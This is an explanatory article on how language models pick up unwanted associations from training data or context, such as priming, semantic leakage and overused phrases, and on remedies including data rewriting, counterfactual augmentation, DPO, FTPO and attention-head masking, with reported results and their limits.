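The Google DeepMind team built Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts, mostly written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to fantastical stories and randomly shuffled words. One describes hurricanes as popular gathering places because of the cold air in their centre, and ends with the statement that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

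The researchers trained a model on one of these texts at a time, mixed in with ordinary training examples. The text replaced one in eight examples for 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. They then had the model complete other sentences on the same theme. After learning the text about hurricanes, the model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

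Sun and colleagues call this *priming*. It is a trained-in association, because the text about hurricanes is no longer in the context when the model writes about polluted water. They measure it by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training, over M test sentences:

Priming score = (1/M) × Σⱼ [P_after(keyword | sentence j) / P_before(keyword | sentence j)]

Suppose there are three test sentences, and training makes "vermilion" 20 times as likely in one, 10 times in another and 3 times in the third. The priming score is the average, (20 + 10 + 3) / 3, or 11. A score of 1 would mean no change on average. To check how well the model learned the text itself, the researchers calculated the same ratio for the keyword in its original sentence.

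Of the eight properties measured before training, the probability the model gave the keyword in its own text was the best predictor of priming. When that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, training on the text usually caused priming. Above that level, there was very little priming. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, which are all old and mostly small. In PaLM 2, three exposures to a text were enough to produce the pattern, even when they were 20 training steps apart.

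Priming mostly affected sentences on the same theme. For example, a text about vermilion had a much weaker effect on sentences about countries or jobs than on sentences about colours.

Nobody knows why surprising words spread more. The model's weights may have to change more to fit a surprising word, which would also affect other answers. Priming and learning increased together over the first five training steps in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

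The prediction also worked much less well when the researchers put the texts into the prompt instead of training the model on them. It is therefore useful for checking training data but unreliable for predicting semantic leakage from a prompt.

A developer could use it by calculating the probability of every important word in a new set of examples and reading the passages around the least likely ones. This would raise many false alarms, because ordinary writing contains many names and other words that a model is unlikely to predict. It could also miss cases like the goblins, because when a model trains on its own earlier answers, most of the words in them were already fairly likely.

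### Two ways to limit the spread

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies for a developer who wants a model to learn a surprising fact without applying it everywhere. One changes the text before training:

1. Find a keyword to which the model gives a very low probability.
2. Have a language model rewrite the passage with the same content, but with an explanation that leads up to the keyword.
3. Make sure that a closely related word comes before the keyword, and that the keyword appears only once, at the end.
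4. Train on the rewritten passage.

For example, one of the original texts contains the absurd claim that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version describes the banana as "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". The word "vermilion" is much less surprising after "red-orange". Sun and colleagues call these intermediate words stepping stones.

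The other remedy leaves the text alone and changes what the model retains from training:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Train on the text as usual, for 20 steps in these experiments.
3. Calculate how much each weight has changed.
4. Return the 8% of weights with the largest changes to their old values, and keep the other changes.

The table shows the typical reduction in the priming score:

| Model | Rewriting the text | Discarding the largest changes |
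|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2b | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7b | about 50% | about 50% |

The models still learned the new text with either remedy. Discarding the largest changes also did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

The results for rewriting may somewhat overstate its effect. Sun and colleagues tried it on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, and extreme cases often look milder when measured again. Still, an ordinary paraphrase reduced priming less, as did a text about the consequences of the claim, so the stepping stones do seem to help. A more serious problem is that the priming score counts only the keyword. A model trained on the new banana text might start to describe polluted water as "red-orange", and the score would not change. The researchers suggest that future work should include synonyms and related words.

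Discarding the largest changes is a surprising remedy, because developers who prune changes normally keep the largest. Sun and colleagues discovered it by accident and can't explain why it works. They tested it on one text at a time, whereas a normal training run uses many thousands of examples. The largest changes in such a run may contain much of what the developer wants the model to learn, so anyone who tries this should also check performance on the main task.

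Both methods are for facts that a model has to learn. They would be less useful against the goblins, where it makes more sense to leave out the examples or rewrite them without the creatures.

### Training on both versions of a sentence

An association can also form because two things appear together too often in the training data. *Counterfactual data augmentation* adds copies of the examples in which one detail is different:

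- **Original:** "The nurse finished her shift."
- **Added copy:** "The nurse finished his shift."

Suppose a dataset has 90 sentences about nurses with "her" and 10 with "his". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 of both, so the word "nurse" no longer predicts the pronoun. Deleting 80 of the sentences with "her" would also balance the data, but it would remove most of the dataset's information about nurses.

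The swap is difficult to automate because "her" becomes "his" in "her shift" but "him" in "the doctor thanked her", and a name or another pronoun later in the text may also have to change.

Counterfactual data augmentation is older than today's chatbots, and researchers are still adapting it. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) applies it to gender bias. *CoBA* (2025) is meant to address several biases at once. Instead of changing as little of the text as possible, it uses a language model to break the text into small statements made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

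*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) is the closest to the goblin case because it applies the method to *preference models*, which score answers according to what people are likely to prefer. The paper cites earlier evidence that generic pairs sometimes have little effect because they are not varied enough, and it uses pairs that target particular biases instead. For the goblins, a pair would be a good answer with a creature metaphor and the same answer without it. Training the reward model to score both equally would remove the advantage of creature metaphors without penalizing playfulness in general.

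Using the method against semantic leakage requires more care. A developer could pair "Tom likes yellow and drives a school bus" with "Tom likes blue and drives a school bus" to teach the model that a person's favourite colour is little evidence of their job. But the developer would have to leave "American school buses are yellow" unchanged, because swapping its colour would teach the model something false. The model would then still link yellow to school buses, and the developer would be relying on it to learn when the link is irrelevant. No published Leak-Rate appears to exist for a model trained this way, and it is unclear whether training on pairs about colours would reduce leakage from other words, such as "koalas".

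### Choosing what to remove, and when

Filtering is simpler than writing pairs, but it can remove good examples along with the bad ones. When OpenAI looked for other creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A filter for the word would have deleted answers about ponds and biology to remove a few odd metaphors, and even a filter for "goblin" would delete stories that are about goblins. It is safer to read a sample of the passages that contain a word before deciding whether to filter it, and to remove only the uses that the task didn't call for.

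All these methods also require the developer to know what to look for. OpenAI checked for goblins in November because one researcher happened to notice a few, and it found the other creatures only after it started looking for goblins. Comparing word frequencies is more systematic. Paech and colleagues made their list of overused phrases by comparing a model's stories with human writing. Comparing an old model with a new one on the same prompts would similarly show which words the new model uses much more often.

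The cost depends mostly on when the developer acts. Filtering examples before training is cheap, and swapped copies add only as many examples as the developer chooses to pair. After training, the developer has to repeat at least the stage that used the bad examples and test the model again. This can be a major expense for a flagship model, which helps explain why OpenAI added an instruction to Codex instead of waiting for a retrained GPT-5.5.

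A small company has an easier task. Suppose it plans to fine-tune an open model on 5,000 customer-service replies, and one employee wrote many of them with sailing metaphors. The company can have the original model answer the same customers, compare how often phrases appear in the two sets of replies, and find that "smooth sailing" and "all hands on deck" are among the most overrepresented in the training set. It can then rewrite those replies in plain language while keeping their useful advice. Before the full run, it can train a trial version on a few hundred replies, at a much lower cost, to check whether the metaphors still appear in answers to new customers.

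## Removing an association from a trained model

A company that downloads Gemma 3 and finds that every heroine in the model's stories is named Elara can't repeat Google's training with cleaned data, but it can give the model a short round of further training or switch off some of its attention heads. There is good evidence that further training reduces overused words and phrases. Switching off heads reduces the repetition of words from the context, but it is much less certain whether it also reduces the influence of related ideas.

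### Preference training

*Preference training* is further training on pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. A pair might be a story about Princess Nadia (better) and the same story about Princess Elara (worse). Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the better ones.

A widely used method is *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and adjusts the new model to reduce this loss:

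loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(P_better / P_better,ref) − ln(P_worse / P_worse,ref) ] )

P is the probability that the model gives an output, "ref" marks the original model's probability, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, and a higher β keeps the new model closer to the original.

Suppose training lowers "Elara" from 60% to 6% and raises "Nadia" from 5% to 20%. The expression in square brackets is ln 4 − ln 0.1, or about 3.7. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.53, so training continues to widen the gap between their probabilities even though "Nadia" is already more than three times as likely as "Elara".

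The loss also depends only on the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall while both names become less likely, as long as the probability of "Elara" drops faster. Paech and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answers and make a model's writing less varied.

### Changing one token at a time

Paech and colleagues developed *Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO) to train into the weights the same bans that their Antislop sampler enforces during decoding. Each training example stops at the point where the unwanted phrase would begin. Theirs for "Elara" has three parts:

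- **Unfinished text:** a request for a story and the start of the model's answer, "Once upon a time, Princess"
- **Rejected token:** "Elara"
- **Preferred alternatives:** "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"

The sampler can collect these examples automatically because, whenever it goes back to remove a banned phrase, it already has the text before the phrase, the token that started it and a set of plausible replacements. Having several replacements reduces the risk that the model swaps one overused name for another, such as Elara for Nadia. In the published settings, the software discards examples with fewer than four alternatives and removes some examples of the most common phrases so that they don't dominate the training.

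#### How the loss limits other changes

The FTPO loss uses logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. In the formulas below, z is a token's current logit and z_ref is its logit in the original model.

| Part of the loss | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | weighted average of ln(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where Δ = z_alternative − z_rejected | Moves each alternative ahead of the rejected token by a margin m |
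| Limit on the listed tokens | average of max(\|z − z_ref\| − τ, 0)² | Lets the rejected token and its alternatives move freely by τ, then holds them back |
| Limit on all other tokens | average of (z − z_ref)² | Holds the rest of the vocabulary in place |

The total is the preference part, plus 0.05 times the limit on the listed tokens, plus 0.4 times the limit on all other tokens. By default, m is 2 logits and τ is 0.5.

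An alternative's weight in the preference part shrinks to zero as its lead approaches the margin, whereas DPO has no such stopping point. Once "Nadia" is 2 logits ahead of "Elara", which makes it about seven times as likely, the example no longer pushes the two names apart.

The limits apply to logits rather than probabilities because probabilities have to add up to 1. When "Elara" becomes less likely, every other word becomes slightly more likely, including words that have nothing to do with names. A limit on changes in probability would counteract this by shifting the logits of those unrelated words, which a limit on logits avoids.

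Measurements on Gemma 3 12B support this design. Training with the default settings lowered the rejected tokens' logits by 3.9 on average and raised the alternatives' by 1.2, while the average for the other tokens changed by only 0.3. Paech and colleagues then altered the safeguards one at a time. When they effectively removed the stopping point, the model dropped 98% of the banned phrases, but its writing score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100 and its output turned into single words repeated over and over. When they removed the limit on the listed tokens, the model dropped 95% of the phrases and scored 40. When they made that limit eight times as strong as the default, the writing was fine but only 56% of the phrases disappeared.

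#### Comparison with DPO

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same examples, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns. They changed only the last five layers and the output layer. They used GPT-5 to score 1,000 short pieces from each version, and Claude Sonnet 4 to score much longer stories. The table also gives results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

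| Version | Banned patterns removed (%) | Writing score | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 88.8 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5 | 88.0 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2 | 88.9 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1 | 84.7 |
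| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6 | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 54.9 | 86.1 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1 | 86.4 |

Whichever list was used, FTPO removed more patterns, and it did less damage on every measure. The difference was greatest in the long stories, where repetition has more room to build up.

With the two shorter lists of banned phrases, FTPO lowered the MMLU score by about 3 points, not much less than the 4 to 5 points lost with DPO. With the longest list, FTPO did not lower the score. There is no obvious reason why banning more phrases should do less harm, so part of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs.

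The table also somewhat overstates FTPO's advantage over DPO. Both methods trained the model until it preferred the alternatives in 85% of the examples, but in a separate test DPO began to damage the writing once that share passed about 40%. A developer using DPO would normally stop earlier or raise β. With β at 1 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% and still removed 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO.

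FTPO also worked well on Mistral Small 3.2, where it removed 89% of a 1,000-pattern list without lowering the writing score. With Llama-3.3-70B, Paech and colleagues had to limit training to the output layer to avoid repetitive text, and suppression fell to 66%.

#### Which associations it can remove

FTPO suits an association learned in training that shows up as particular words, such as the name Elara or the goblins in OpenAI's models. A developer could take an unfinished sentence such as "There's a", mark "goblin" as rejected, and offer "bug", "problem" and "mistake" as alternatives. The training would cover gremlins and pigeons only if the developer listed them too.

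Like the sampler's scores, these suppression figures count only listed patterns, but Paech and colleagues have some evidence that the model hasn't started overusing others. They compared the 200 most overused words and phrases of many models with those of human authors, and the FTPO version of Gemma was closer to the humans than any other model they tested. This comparison reveals little about themes, so a model that no longer writes "Elara" may still open every story in a candlelit castle.

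Semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt draws the output toward its meaning, is harder to fit into this format. For "He likes yellow. He works as a", the rejected token would be "school", the start of "school bus driver". But "school" is also the start of "school teacher", so the training would discourage a good answer too. Even if the model stopped writing that people who like yellow drive school buses, it might still write that people who like koalas eat eucalyptus. Paech and colleagues did not test FTPO on associations of this kind.

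### Training a model to obey a ban

Preference training can also make a model better at following an instruction to avoid a topic. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) worked on what they call the Pink Elephant Problem in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. In their example, a chatbot for students applying to British universities is instructed not to bring up American ones, but it recommends Stanford when a student asks for help.

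They wanted to train the general skill of avoiding whatever the instruction names, which requires examples on many topics. They produced these mostly with other language models:

1. GPT-4 listed about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. One member of each pair was the forbidden topic and the other was the one to discuss instead.
2. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot drifts from the permitted topic to the forbidden one.
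3. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic.
4. Software removed conversations in which the rewrite had failed or the chatbot had mentioned the topic too early.

The original reply and its rewrite form a pair for DPO, with the rewrite marked as better. Castricato and colleagues call this *Direct Principle Feedback*. In earlier methods, a person or a model ranked several answers, which gave the developer less control over how the two answers in a pair differed.

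Castricato and colleagues used the final dataset of 162,000 conversations to train two versions of OpenHermes, an open chatbot based on Llama 2. They then tested the models on pairs of topics that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model mentioned the forbidden topic. GPT-4 identified the mentions. On a sample of 200 answers, its labels matched one human annotator's 98.5% of the time and another's 94.5% of the time.

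| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34 | 15 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

Before training, the instruction had no effect on the larger OpenHermes model and seemed to increase the mentions slightly in the smaller one. After training, it roughly halved the mentions in both. Scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a small drop for the 13-billion-parameter model on a conversation test, from 6.28 to 6.09 out of 10.

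In the column without an instruction, the trained models brought up the topic just as often as before, so the training did not remove the habit. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 this way, the model might have obeyed the goblin instruction in Codex more reliably, but it would still have mentioned goblins wherever the instruction was missing. However, the training works for topics the developer never thought of, and the model can still mention goblins for users who want them.

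The result is mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 did as well in 2024 without this training and newer models have been trained far more to follow instructions. The experiment also used prompts that named a replacement topic, so it doesn't show how well a prohibition alone would have worked. Castricato and colleagues also briefly tried amplifying the instruction during decoding, using the method of Sanchez and colleagues at a strength of 1.5, but it made almost no difference.

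### Switching off attention heads

Developers can also try to remove an association without training, which changes the model's weights, by disabling some of the attention heads that carry information from the context to the word the model is about to write. Each head adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so software can disable a head by multiplying its output by zero.

Niu and colleagues, who discovered contextual entrainment (the rise in probability of any token already in the context), looked for the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. Testing the 1,024 heads one at a time would miss heads that work together, so they searched for a whole set at once:

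1. Give each head a switch, with an adjustable probability that it is off.
2. Run the model on questions with a distracting sentence in front, such as a question about Nigeria's capital after a statement about Germany's.
3. Adjust the probabilities to improve the objective below, without changing the model's weights.
4. Keep the set of switches with the best effect and the fewest disabled heads, and test it on new questions.

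The search looks for the lowest value of

L = (z_distracting − z_correct) + λ × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H) / H

Here z is a token's logit, dᵢ is the probability that head i is off, H is the number of heads, and λ, which was 1 in these experiments, sets the penalty for disabling a head. The first part rewards a larger lead for the right answer, and the second discourages disabling heads that make no difference. Researchers call the resulting set of switches a *mask*.

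#### What the mask did

For questions about capital cities, the search disabled 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. With those heads off, a distracting sentence raised the wrong city's logit by only 0.1, instead of 4.2, and still raised the right city's logit by 1.7. Deleting the sentence would also have removed this benefit, which disabling the heads mostly preserved.

Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 14 other kinds of fact, such as currencies, the colours of fruit and the companies behind products. Each needed a different set of 30 to 110 heads, or about 3% to 11% of the total. The mask for capitals worked almost as well on a country's largest city as the mask made for that relation. It was much weaker on company headquarters, where it raised the right answer's lead from 3.9 to 6.8 logits, while the mask made for headquarters raised it to 14.7.

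The masks also did more than undo the distraction. For the colours inside fruit, the right colour led the wrong one by about 2.4 logits when there was no distracting sentence. The sentence cut that lead to about 1, and the mask raised it to 11. This happened because the objective always rewards a larger lead, not a return to the model's normal behaviour. A larger lead helps when one answer is right, but in a story or a choice of job it could lead to over-avoidance, where the model steers away from whatever the prompt mentioned.

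#### Tests for side effects

Niu and colleagues report that removing the heads does little harm elsewhere. They tested the mask for capital cities in three ways:

- **Other facts.** They checked whether the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. For most kinds of fact, the share changed by 4 points or less in either direction, but for the continent of a landmark it fell from 97% to 83%.
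- **Learning from examples in the prompt.** Accuracy on spelling correction and translation fell by 3 points at most, and simple addition was unaffected.
- **General knowledge.** The average on ten subjects from MMLU fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. Virology dropped by 5 points and US history rose by 2.5.

A top-ten test is lenient, because an answer can slip from first place to ninth without affecting the score. Niu and colleagues also counted how often the right answer came first, but they consider this measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green). That explanation is less convincing for questions about which country a landmark is in, where the share of right answers ranked first fell from 72% to 54.5%.

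The top-three results aren't useful here because one column of the published scores may be a copying error. The masked model's top-three scores are identical to its top-ten scores for all 15 kinds of fact, which would be very unlikely if both columns were correct.

The search also gives a different result each time. Five new searches for the capital-city heads each disabled between 60 and 96 heads, instead of the original 36. Any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads. That is far more than the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but there is no single set of entrainment heads to find. Other researchers have seen backup heads take over when the usual ones are disabled, and Niu and colleagues suspect something similar here. They present the work as a step toward understanding distraction and do not propose a remedy.

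### Heads shared by many kinds of fact

A separate mask for each kind of fact is impractical for a chatbot, since its users may ask about anything. Liu and Chu therefore looked for heads that matter across many kinds of fact. They measured entrainment of whole sentences in 26 models, but ran the masking experiments on six: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

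In their prompts, a statement such as "Paris is part of France" precedes a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" Their objective is

L = softplus(C − R) + α × KL(P_all ‖ P_mask) + λ × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_H) / H

C is the average log-probability per token of the sentence from the context, and R is the same average for the answer the model would have given without that sentence. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), flattens out once R is well above C, so the search gains little from making the sentence even less likely.

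The middle part compares the model's next-token probabilities for the question alone, with all heads on (P_all) and with the mask applied (P_mask). The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ, so this part penalises masks that change the model's behaviour when there is no distraction. The last part again adds a penalty for each disabled head. Liu and Chu set α to 1 and λ to 2.

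They trained one mask for each of 16 kinds of fact, then collected the heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks disabled. These *shared heads* made up 2% to 4% of the heads in each model. The table gives averages over the six models. Entrainment is the average rise in log-probability per token of a sentence when that sentence is in the context.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Correct without a distracting sentence (%) | Correct with one (%) |
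|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random heads, same number as the shared ones | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Heads chosen for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

With all heads on, having the sentence in the context made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely, on average. Switching off the shared heads reduced this to about 3 times. Switching off random heads made no difference, so the reduction is specific to the shared heads.

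Liu and Chu conclude that the shared heads can be disabled without hurting the model's performance. Their figures support this for the instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned Llama, for example, scored 82.8% without a distracting sentence, 77.7% with one, and 82.2% with one and the shared heads off. Base models did worse. With the shared heads off, Gemma-2-9B lost 8.7 points on questions without a distracting sentence, nearly twice what it lost with random heads off. On questions with a distracting sentence, disabling the shared heads raised its accuracy only from 7.8% to 9.3%.

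The evidence for "no harm" is also narrow. It comes from short questions about the same 16 kinds of fact that Liu and Chu used to find the heads. They report no tests of reasoning, long answers or creative writing with the heads turned off.

### Repeated words and related ideas

These experiments measured whether a model repeats text it has been given. A mask that stops a model from repeating "yellow" might not stop it from associating yellow with school bus drivers.

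The same heads could be responsible for both repeated words and related ideas. A head that carries information about "yellow" to the end of the sentence may make both "yellow" and "school bus" more likely, so disabling it would reduce both. But feed-forward networks, or heads that the search had no reason to disable, could also produce the related idea. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Liu and Chu measured semantic leakage with the heads disabled, so their success with repetition doesn't establish whether the same method reduces leakage.

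In Liu and Chu's experiments, the masks made for each kind of fact removed entrainment almost completely on average in five of the six models (all but the base version of Gemma). A distracting sentence still lowered these five models' accuracy by about 4 points with the masks, compared with about 9 points with all heads on. Something other than repeating the sentence probably causes the remaining loss, though single words such as "France" may instead have kept an advantage that an average over the whole sentence doesn't show.

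These results may also not hold for larger models. All six masked models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Liu and Chu found that larger models showed less literal repetition and more influence from related topics, so masks that target repetition may address a smaller part of the problem in those models.

The choice of distracting sentences matters too. Both teams searched for heads using sentences of the same kind as the question, such as a sentence about one capital before a question about another. In the Cerebras-GPT models that Kukreja and colleagues tested, the boost from a related sentence fell from 7.1 logits in the smallest model to 3.9 in the largest, while the boost from an irrelevant sentence rose from 3.0 to 4.6. An unwanted association usually starts with an irrelevant word, so a mask designed for related sentences may target the wrong heads.

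Someone with an open model could test this by running the 109 prompts by Gonen and colleagues, with their controls, under three conditions: all heads on, the shared heads off, and the same number of random heads off. If the Leak-Rate moved closer to 50% only when the shared heads were off, those heads would matter for related ideas as well as repetition. The tester should count literal repeats separately, because a drop in repeats of "yellow" alone could lower the Leak-Rate even if related ideas still leaked.

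If that failed, the same search could target leakage. The goal would be to find the smallest set of heads whose removal makes the model's next-word probabilities after "He likes yellow. He works as a" match those after the control prompt "He works as a". Matching the control, instead of only lowering the probability of "school", would also guard against over-avoidance.

### Access, side effects and upkeep

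All of these methods require access to the model's weights, or at least to its internal calculations. Companies that own closed models can use the methods on them, but everyone else is limited to open models. Someone who uses GPT or Claude through a chat window or an ordinary API can't switch off an attention head, for example.

Once found, a mask adds almost no computation, and software can turn it on for one request and off for the next. This is valuable because users usually want the model to copy from the context, for example to repeat a customer's name, a figure from a contract or a variable from earlier in a program. Niu and colleagues tested some use of context, since the model had to pick up a pattern from examples, but neither team tested whether a masked model can still find and repeat a particular detail. Before using a mask, a developer should give the model a long document, ask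 for names and numbers from it, and compare the error rates with the heads on and off.

FTPO carries less risk of this kind because it changes specific words in specific positions. Its main side effect is that the model may avoid a word even when it is appropriate. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a story that uses a banned phrase exactly three times, and report that their methods still allow such phrases when the task requires them. A developer can also store the changes as an *adapter*, a separate file of adjustments that leaves the original weights intact, and remove it if something goes wrong.

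Each new version of a model requires repeating most of the work. A mask lists positions, such as the fifth head in layer 12, and that head may do something different after retraining. An FTPO adapter fits only the weights it was trained on. The list of banned phrases may also need replacing, because overused phrases differ between model families, although some are nearly universal. Paech and colleagues found "flickered" among the most overused words of 66 of the 67 models they examined.

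Training examples are easier to reuse on a new model than masks are, but a licence may forbid it. Castricato and colleagues generated their conversations with a model based on Llama 2, whose licence did not allow them to train other families of models on the results. Producing that dataset took about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the prototypes before it took ten times as long. FTPO's automatic pipeline is much easier to run again. A company that wants to keep the name Elara out of its stories can save its prompts and test scripts and, when the next Gemma model is released, check whether it overuses the name before training it not to.
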